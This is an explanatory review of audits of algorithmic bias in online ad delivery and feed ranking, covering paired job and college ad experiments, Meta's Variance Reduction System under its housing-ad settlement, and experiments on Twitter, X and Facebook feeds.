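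A system that learns from past clicks could predict a group's interest wrongly or accurately. Meta acknowledges that a model may misjudge a group's interest if it hasn't learned from sufficiently diverse data. It also gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in physics. A prediction of their interest could be accurate and still repeat an old disadvantage. Both cases look the same from outside the platform, and click rates do little to distinguish them because they leave out people who never saw the ad.

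Even if the records were accurate, the objective could still have contributed to the skew. All of the job ads aimed to get clicks, so the system may have magnified a modest difference in interest, as it did with the warehouse ad. To measure how much of the 90% male audience for lumber jobs came from this effect, a researcher would need to know how often men and women would click if Facebook showed the ad to people at random. Ali and colleagues suggest random delivery as a possible remedy for some ads, and it would also provide these click rates.

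The price effect is harder to blame on click data, because better records of who clicks would not make women cheaper to reach. Women clicked on the science careers ad more often than men did. In the budget test, the ad and the target audience stayed the same, but the share of men among the people who saw the ad changed with the budget.

If more men than women are qualified for lumber work, that may also innocently explain some of the gap between the lumber and cashier job ads. Varying the ads' budgets or pictures can't test this explanation.

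## Ad experiments that control for job qualifications and vary the campaign goal

Under US employment law, differences in qualifications can justify skewed job ads, so Facebook could cite such differences to explain the results for lumber and cashier jobs. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed the experiments in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* to rule out this explanation.

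### Similar jobs with different workforces

The researchers used the paired-ad method and picked pairs of jobs that require much the same skills but have very different proportions of men and women.

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (women hold 19% of all jobs, and perhaps 14% of technical ones) | Netflix (women hold 35% of technical jobs) |
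| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% of sales staff at jewelers) |

If a platform chose viewers only by their qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same mix of men and women. If it instead followed the gender skew of the companies' existing workforces, the Domino's ad should reach a larger share of men than the Instacart ad.

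The ads ran on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Each linked to a real vacancy, had neutral text and pictures, and cost up to $50. The target audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had roughly equal numbers of men and women. The researchers chose "conversions" as the campaign goal, so the platforms looked for people likely to take an action such as applying. They ran each of the three pairs of ads with three different audiences, for nine comparisons on each platform.

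For each comparison they calculated

Z = (difference between the two ads' shares of women) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the share of women among the viewers of both ads together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. If the platform treated the two ads alike, Z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Every ad had more than 340 views, and many had several thousand.

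On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforces. For the sales jobs, Z was at least 11. A high Z means chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap may still be moderate. With 5,000 views per ad, for example, a gap of 11 percentage points gives a Z of about 11. The formula also assumes the views are independent, which only Facebook can check.

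Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked with Korolova on the earlier study of lumber and cashier ads, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He acknowledged that selling cars and selling jewelry might require different qualifications, but thought the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible.

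However, the pairs don't control for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad because they know the company better or prefer the work. Facebook's delivery would then repeat the existing split between men and women even if its predictions were accurate.

### How much the LinkedIn result shows

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth, for the sales jobs, was just over the threshold. Nine such tests would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of skew.

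The LinkedIn tests were also less sensitive. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers targeted men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, then inferred gender from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race. But LinkedIn hides a viewer's county when an ad has only one or two viewers there, so the viewer's gender was unknown for 31–43% of views in the audience shown below. The shares of women are calculated from the paper's counts.

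| Ad | Total views | Views with gender inferred | Women's share of those views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 806 | 474 | 49.2% |
| Instacart | 757 | 426 | 54.5% |
| Nvidia | 859 | 490 | 52.7% |
| Netflix | 907 | 512 | 53.1% |
| Leith Automotive | 454 | 305 | 52.5% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 521 | 358 | 46.4% |

Women's share was 5.3 points higher for Instacart than for Domino's, in the same direction as the difference between their existing workforces. But the gap was not statistically significant (Z = 1.6); with this few views, it had to be about 6.5 points. The gap for the sales jobs was in the opposite direction from the existing workforces, and the engineering ads were almost even. Together, the three pairs show no sign of a consistent skew, though they could easily have missed a small one.

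Mistakes about viewers' gender could also have hidden a skew. The researchers gave LinkedIn only first and last names, so some ads may have reached people with the same name in the wrong county, where a man would be counted as a woman. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) show in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that errors in inferred race or gender can make an audit miss skew, especially when the sample or the skew is small. For example, if an audit mislabels a fifth of each group, a true gap of 10 points looks like a gap of 6. They propose a correction for audits whose error rates are known, and show with simulated ads that it can detect skew that the uncorrected test misses.

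### Asking for reach instead of conversions

The researchers then ran the Facebook ads again with the goal of "reach", under which Facebook tries to show an ad to as many people in the target audience as possible. The gap between the paired ads narrowed for all three kinds of job, but it remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons: all three for engineers, and two of three each for drivers and sales staff.

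This is the closest an outside audit of Facebook has come to changing the objective while keeping the data the same. The jobs stayed the same, and Facebook's records of past behavior can't have changed much between the two sets of ads. The narrowing therefore suggests that asking for conversions caused part of the skew. However, the reach ads ran at a different time from the conversion ads, and changing the goal may also have changed which records the system used. The paper concludes only that the choice of goal "may" affect the amount of skew.

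The gap left under "reach" could come from Facebook's data, its own objective or both. Choosing reach changes only the advertiser's goal. The ad still enters Facebook's auction, where a quality score or some other prediction could favor men for one ad and women for the other. The remaining gap shows that the platform contributes to the skew even when the advertiser hasn't asked for responses.

A comparison on Google Search shows a difference between two goals on a real campaign. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke ran two campaigns for its small-business website with the same settings apart from the goal. Over 31 weeks, men made up 55.0% of views in the campaign that maximized clicks and 48.6% in the one that maximized conversions, which here meant a further click on a useful link on the website. (These figures leave out people whose gender Google could not infer.)

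In the click campaign, men who saw the ad clicked more often than women did. In the conversion campaign, women were slightly more likely than men to continue to the useful links. The pattern resembles that of the warehouse ad, where predicting clicks favored men and predicting applications favored women. But Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause, and the conversion campaign's audience shifted between mostly men and mostly women from week to week.

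Campaigns aimed at conversions had a larger skew on Facebook and a smaller one on Google, so neither goal reliably avoids skew. The effect depends on how each group responds to the particular ad and on what the platform counts as a conversion.

### Ads for colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to race. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online, part-time degrees, and none was very selective.

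Each ad ran on Meta's platform for 24 hours with a $50 budget and the goal of bringing people to the college's website. Each target audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina, and the researchers inferred race from location, as Ali and colleagues did. They ran every pair again with the regions reversed.

One set of ads had neutral pictures, such as a campus or logo, and nearly identical text. Another set came from the colleges' own advertising. For these, the researchers chose a picture with a Black person for each for-profit college and one with a white person for each public college, because those choices were more common in the colleges' ads. The table shows how much larger the Black share of viewers was for the for-profit college than for the public one in each arrangement of the regions.

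| Colleges (Black share of students) | Gap with neutral ads | Gap with the colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) and Colorado State (7%) | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental (29%) and Fort Hays State (2%) | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
| Monroe (42%) and Arizona State (7%) | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

Every ad reached at least 1,500 people, and all the gaps except the 2-point one were significant. The researchers used a one-sided test, with a threshold of 1.64, because they had predicted the direction of the skew.

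With neutral ads, the gap was largest for the pair of colleges whose student bodies differed most and smallest for the pair whose student bodies differed least. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this order if Meta's system had learned who usually responds to each college. With the colleges' own ads, the pair that had the smallest gap had the largest. So the advertiser's choice of picture affects the gap a lot, although the platform decides how to use the picture.

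The researchers also tested three for-profit colleges from a government list of schools that had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. Ads for two of them reached a significantly larger share of Black viewers than ads for the public colleges did (52% versus 44% in one comparison). The third showed a small gap in the same direction that could have been due to chance.

The audit could not control for every difference between the paired colleges, such as name recognition. All the ad campaigns had the same goal, website visits, so the study does not compare goals.

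### Removing gender and age from the inputs

Another way to look for the cause is to change the information the system uses. Facebook's "Lookalike Audiences" tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. After a legal settlement in 2019, Facebook made a version called "Special Ad Audiences" for housing, job and credit ads. This version doesn't use age, gender, zip code or several other personal details.

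Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. With a list of only women, women accounted for 96.1% of views using the ordinary tool and 91.2% using the new one. With a list of men, men accounted for over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The two tools' results for age were also close.

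To test for differences by race, the researchers measured how much the audiences overlapped with larger lists of voters. An audience that the new tool built from a list of Black voters included 62% of a larger list of Black voters in North Carolina, but only 12% of a similar list of white voters. This evidence is suggestive, since most people in the tool's audiences were on neither list.

The researchers also imagined an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff, 11,000 of which matched users, and gave the list to the new tool. When they showed a job ad to the resulting audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

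Deleting gender from the inputs changes little because many other facts about a person, such as the pages they like, are related to gender. The tool looks for people who resemble those on the advertiser's list, so if everyone on the list is a woman, any detail that is more common among women helps it find matches. The imbalance comes from the list, and the objective of finding similar people preserves it. The experiment shows that removing a few columns of data doesn't fix the skew, but not how the tool would behave with a different objective.

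Ad delivery can then add its own skew. When Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted different job ads at the same roughly gender-balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw one for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

### Recent audits of other platforms

Audits of other platforms have given more mixed results. Wu (2025) ran 61 experiments on Google's Display Network, which places ads on many websites and apps, for an undergraduate thesis titled *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements*. Ads shown across the whole network consistently reached an audience that was 63% male, while ads restricted to YouTube's website reached men and women equally. Unlike in the Facebook experiments, pictures that suggested men or women had no consistent effect on who saw the ads. Where the ads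 appeared had the largest effect, so an advertiser could get a skewed audience by accepting the default setting.

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, studied job recommendations rather than ads. On China's four largest job boards, they created male and female profiles that were otherwise identical. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience. These differences are small, but the method measures only the effect of stating a gender. Real men and women also have different click and search histories, and a system that ignores gender can still learn from those, as the Facebook audience tool did.

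*From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 automated TikTok accounts to record about 80,000 videos. Ads made up 29.4% of the videos in the first study, and up to 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared videos. In a second study, the most expensive phone received the smallest share of ads and the cheapest received the largest discounts. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so these differences could come from the advertisers' targeting or from TikTok's delivery.

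### An experiment inside the platform

The 2021 job-ad paper names biased training data and optimization for engagement as possible sources of the Facebook skew, but does not determine which is responsible. As with the lumber ads, outside auditors can't tell whether Facebook misjudges women's interest in driving for Domino's or magnifies a small but real difference between women's and men's interest.

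The platform itself could separate these explanations. It would first set aside some ad space, outside the auction, and show a wide range of job ads to men and women at random. The log would record how people respond when earlier predictions don't affect which ads they see. Reliably distinguishing a click rate of 2.2% from one of 2.0% requires about 80,000 views by each gender, which is a lot for outside researchers but very little for Facebook.

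The platform would then train two copies of its prediction model, one on its ordinary log and one on the random log. The logs should be the same size so that neither model has the advantage of more examples. Finally, the platform would randomly divide users into four groups, one for each combination of model and delivery rule, and show them the Domino's and Instacart ads, again outside the auction so that prices play no part. The first rule is the usual one, which favors the people most likely to respond. The second divides showings in proportion to the predictions. The models would stop learning during the test to keep a feedback loop from affecting the result.

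The table gives invented results, as the gap in women's share of views between the Instacart and Domino's ads.

| Training data | Favor the likeliest responders | Divide in proportion to predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20 points | 6 points |
| Log of random showings | 12 points | 2 points |

Replacing the ordinary log with the random log under the usual rule reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, so a misleading log is only part of the cause. Keeping the ordinary log and changing the rule reduces the gap to 6 points, so the rule matters more in this example.

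The platform could also check each ad without comparing it to another. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes Meta's system, defines a group's *eligible ratio* as its share of all ad views by people in the target audience, and its *delivery ratio* as its share of the views of one particular ad. If women had 50% of the eligible views and 38% of an ad's actual views, the ad would have a 12-point skew. Outside auditors can't calculate this skew because they don't know who was online.

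A random log would correct for the platform's past choices about whom to show an ad, but not for inequality elsewhere, such as the shortage of role models in Meta's physics example. If that inequality made women less interested in a job, the experiment's estimate of the delivery rule's effect would include any skew the rule produced from that difference in interest.

In the education audit, Imana and colleagues call on platforms to give researchers a standard way to examine the outputs of their algorithms while protecting users' privacy. Access to Facebook's predictions would let researchers check whether it predicts different responses from men and women to the same ad, but not whether those predictions are correct.

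## What happened when Meta changed its ad delivery

Outside auditors can change an ad's picture, budget or goal, but only Meta can change how its auctions choose a winner. Meta made such a change for US housing ads in January 2023, as part of a legal settlement. Comparing ads delivered with and without the change shows how much skew a new delivery rule can remove.

### The settlement

On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department announced a lawsuit against Meta and a proposed settlement. The lawsuit accused Meta of violating the Fair Housing Act with housing ads that discriminated by race, sex and five other characteristics, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed, and stopped using its Special Ad Audiences tool for housing ads. It also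 agreed to build a system that would make the people who see a housing ad more closely match the audience the advertiser chose.

The Justice Department's complaint alleged, in part, that Meta fed data about users, including their sex and race, into the algorithms that predict which ads are relevant to them. The remedy, however, set targets for who sees the ads and left Meta to work out how to meet them. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta's running account of the project, reports that the company extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023.

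### How the system corrects a bid

The VRS compares a group's delivery ratio, which is its share of the views of one ad, with its eligible ratio, which is its share of all ad views by people in the target audience over the previous 30 days. People who see more ads therefore count for more in the eligible ratio. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman sees 60 ads a month and each man sees 40, women's eligible ratio is 60%.

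Meta calls the gap between the two ratios *variance*, which is different from variance in statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Suppose men get 0.4 of an ad's views and women get 0.6, and both have an eligible ratio of 0.5. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving a tenth of the ad's views from women to men would close the gap. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black people, Hispanic people, white people and everyone else. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

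The system then applies a multiplier to the bid, which changes the ad's score in the auction. For example, if we ignore ad quality, a multiplier of 1.1 would raise an ad's value from 5.0 to 5.5 cents and let it beat a rival worth 5.1 cents.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes a design in which the multipliers have fixed sizes. The upward multiplier is large enough to bring a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one sends it to the bottom about 85% of the time. One program determines which way to move the bid to correct for gender, and another does the same for race. If their outputs differ, the system doesn't raise the bid.

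Neither program is given the user's gender or race. Each gets a numerical summary of the person's behavior and the direction of the ad's current gaps. During training, a program earns points when views go to an under-represented group and loses points when they go to an over-represented one, so it has to learn which behavior is more common in which group. The programs help reduce skew by using the same link between behavior and gender that let Special Ad Audiences reproduce it.

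The VRS is a feedback loop that measures who has seen an ad, adjusts the bids and measures again. Unlike the loop in the policing model, it works against an imbalance because its objective is to shrink the gap.

### Meta's test and the official checks

Meta tested two versions of the system in a two-week experiment on its platforms. The version that could only raise bids reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. These are relative reductions, so if 20% of ads had been above the threshold, a 76% reduction would leave about 5% above it.

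The settlement set targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The table shows the May to August 2024 results for ads with more than 1,000 views, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Characteristic | Variance threshold | Target coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
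| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the settlement's official reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data. However, Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, could do little to check Meta's totals and received no information about costs. The coverage figures also lack a comparison with similar ads delivered without the VRS, so they can't show how much difference it made.

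### A test from outside

Advertisers have to declare housing ads, and doing so activates the VRS. Imana and colleagues used this to switch the system on and off. They ran each of six ads twice, declaring one copy as a housing ad and leaving the other undeclared. None of the ads had anything to do with housing, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

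Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and the goal of bringing people to a website. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers ran each ad with three audiences to measure race, which they inferred from location, and three to measure gender, for a total of 36 pairs.

Without the VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure race. With it, racial variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender results are less informative because gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS.

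The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the VRS. This gave 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. The method is partly circular, since ads tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also counted how many Facebook accounts matched the voters on their lists, and the split was almost the same, 43% to 57%.

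The two copies of each ad also had to target different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, so they may have competed against different advertisers. That could explain a difference in one pair, but it is unlikely to have produced the same result in all 18.

### What the result says about the cause

The two copies had the same pictures and text, and their audiences were random samples of the same voters. As Meta describes it, the VRS changes only the bids, not the click predictions. This removed most of the racial skew, so changing the delivery rule can fix skew without retraining the click model on better data.

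The VRS could have worked even if the data contributed to the skew. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click on an apartment ad, at 2.0%, but the platform has too few records of women and predicts 1.6% for them. Multiplying the ad's bids for women by 1.25 cancels the error. The same multiplier also closes the gap if the records are accurate and women really do click 1.6% of the time, or if the predictions are equal but rival advertisers bid 25% more for women. Because the VRS corrects the skew in all three cases, we can't tell from its success which one Meta had.

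The VRS also needs its own data, including users' self-reported gender, estimates of race and records of past auctions. Meta uses this data to reduce a gap between groups rather than to predict clicks, so the VRS changes the objective as well as how the auction works. If Meta later trains its click model on the corrected deliveries, the VRS will have changed the training data too.

### Job and credit ads

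Meta uses the VRS for job and credit ads voluntarily, with no legal targets. Imana and colleagues tested it by running the hair product ad with each kind of declaration, using three audiences.

| Declared as | Black users' share of views |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance from the estimated eligible ratio of 42% stayed above 10% when the ad was labeled as employment or credit. This was only one ad, and it had nothing to do with jobs or loans. But when the researchers labeled the same ad as housing, with the same kind of audience, delivery came close to the eligible ratio. Meta evidently had a system that could correct the skew and applied it much more weakly where the settlement did not require it.

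### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the VRS changes their bids or costs.

Some extra cost is hard to avoid when one group is more expensive to reach. At the prices in the earlier example ($12 per 1,000 views by men and $20 by women), $600 buys 50,000 views if they all go to men, but only 37,500 if half go to women. With the even split, women would see the ad more and men less.

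*Leveling down* is worse than this, because the better-off group loses and the other group gains nothing. Imana and colleagues looked for it in the hair product ad. In four of six pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot and the other had no matching gain. Baumann and colleagues' simulation prevented leveling down by keeping the total number of showings constant, but the settlement has no such rule.

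Variance under the settlement is also based on views rather than the number of people reached. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, each group has half the views, so the variance is zero. Real campaigns won't be that extreme, but the gender split of views does differ from the gender split of people reached, as it did for Lambrecht and Tucker's science careers ad.

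Another weakness is that the coverage targets count every ad once, whatever its size. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using about 33,000 political ads, whose sizes Meta makes public, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the views. The researchers don't say Meta has done this, but they recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers to prevent it.

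Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS covers only race and gender, and treats them separately. Suppose an ad gets 50 views from Black men, 50 from white women and none from anyone else. The ad is perfectly balanced by race and by gender, but no Black women have seen it.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They made this comparison 36 times with the same six ads. In the great majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

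This suggests that much of the VRS's extra cost comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. But the comparison was with the VRS, not with ordinary delivery, so fairness may still add some cost. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal numbers of views. Advertisers couldn't use the method themselves for housing or job ads, because Meta doesn't let them target those ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race it already makes for the VRS.

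Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting on the state agency's Google ads, which promoted a small-business website and so faced no such ban. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group by itself. Leaving that group out would have conflicted with the agency's aim of reaching everyone, particularly since people without a label are more likely to be poor or nonbinary. The researchers therefore ran one campaign for men and one for women, with equal budgets, and alternated which of the two also included unknown users.

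The table shows men's share of views among users with a known gender. The agency wanted 50%.

| Campaign goal | Original campaign | Split, one gender only | Split, one gender plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

In the click campaigns that each targeted one gender, men accounted for 49.9% of spending but 52.2% of views. Views by women cost more, so an equal split of the money bought fewer of them. The same price difference moved the conversion campaigns from slightly too few men to slightly too many. An agency that wanted equal views would have to keep moving money toward women as prices changed.

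Corpus and Koenecke recommend the version with unknown users as a compromise between skew and cost. The evidence that it reduces skew in views is weak, because its results are so close to those of the original campaigns that chance could explain the difference for either goal. The original campaigns also ran from April to November 2024 and the split ones for six weeks in early 2025, so other things may have changed in between. The effect on cost was clearer. Both kinds of split cost more per view than the original campaigns, and targeting only one gender cost the most.

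### After the court's oversight

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026, but the official pages on the settlement stop well before then. The Justice Department's case summary lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and revised that December. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* was last changed on January 24, 2025. Meta's account still described the VRS in July 2026, but its latest entry dates from December 2023.

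This evidence doesn't establish whether Meta still corrects housing ads, or how strongly. The job and credit results are a reason to check, because the system produced them when no court was enforcing a target. Outside researchers could find out by repeating the paired test, which needs only ordinary advertising accounts and $40 per pair.

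## Experiments on live recommendation feeds

Social media feeds rank posts much as ad auctions rank ads, but without payment. The platform scores each post by how it predicts the user will respond, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

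If a feed fills up with angry political posts, the platform may be maximizing the wrong thing, or users may like angry posts. Click logs can't show which, because someone who spends two minutes on an insulting post leaves the same record whether or not they were glad to see it. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. A feed that maximizes engagement relies on revealed preferences.

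Researchers separate the two explanations by comparing a platform's feed with an alternative, usually a *chronological* feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

### What users click and what they say they want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from two versions of their own feeds. Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

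The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
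| Reader's feelings about their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see similar tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Yet participants liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better overall, and they liked its political choices less. This is evidence that the algorithm does not simply give people the politics they want. People may describe themselves as more high-minded than they are, so their survey answers may not reflect their real preferences. Still, the results show that what people said they preferred differed from what kept them on the platform, and that Twitter's objective favored the latter.

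Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets that each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Since only the ranking rule changed, this comes close to changing the objective while holding the data fixed.

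The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Suppose a Democrat's 20 tweets include three in which Democrats insult Republicans and three in which Republicans insult Democrats, and she asks for more of the first kind and none of the second. Ranking by her answers would halve the number of insults, but all the remaining ones would be aimed at Republicans. The new feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's.

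One possible remedy is to break ties in favor of tweets without hostility. Milli and colleagues found that this greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. However, they had not planned the analysis of stated preferences in advance, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of the available tweets. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, which might contain more polite tweets from the other side. It would also have to find out what users want, since most never fill in a survey.

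The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also gave their reactions immediately after reading each tweet, so the study can't show whether the effects last.

### Turning the algorithm off

The best-known test of lasting effects, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found almost none. On each of the two platforms studied, Facebook and Instagram, more than 20,000 US users took part. Randomly chosen participants got a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the presidential election, and the rest kept their ordinary feeds.

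Iyer (2023) summarizes the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked, shared and commented less. On Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what they saw, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

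Researchers in the same project also tested more specific changes to Facebook's feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Another experiment removed reshared posts, and it also had no significant effect on polarization. One likely reason is that political news is only a small part of what people see on Facebook, and they get political information from many other places.

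Meta's researchers carried out the project with outside academics. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the ordinary Facebook feed that Guess and colleagues were using for comparison, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

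Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ordinary feed's figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 78 without them, and the ordinary feed's advantage would have been 22%. The true correction is uncertain because the drop began 40 days into the study, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election rumors could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

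The correction matters for the conclusion from the experiment that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure whether the emergency changes affected people's beliefs.

### Turning the algorithm on

Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm had already influenced them, turning it off for three months might not undo that.

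*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between the two. The researchers asked active users in the United States which feed they used, then randomly assigned each person to a feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

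The table compares people who kept their usual feed with those who switched.

| Outcome | Kept chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Kept algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
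| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations). A shortage of participants can't explain why the second effect was so small, because the group that started with the algorithm on was about three times as large as the group that started with it off.

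Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation based on whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Conservative accounts would supply 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing much of what it had introduced.

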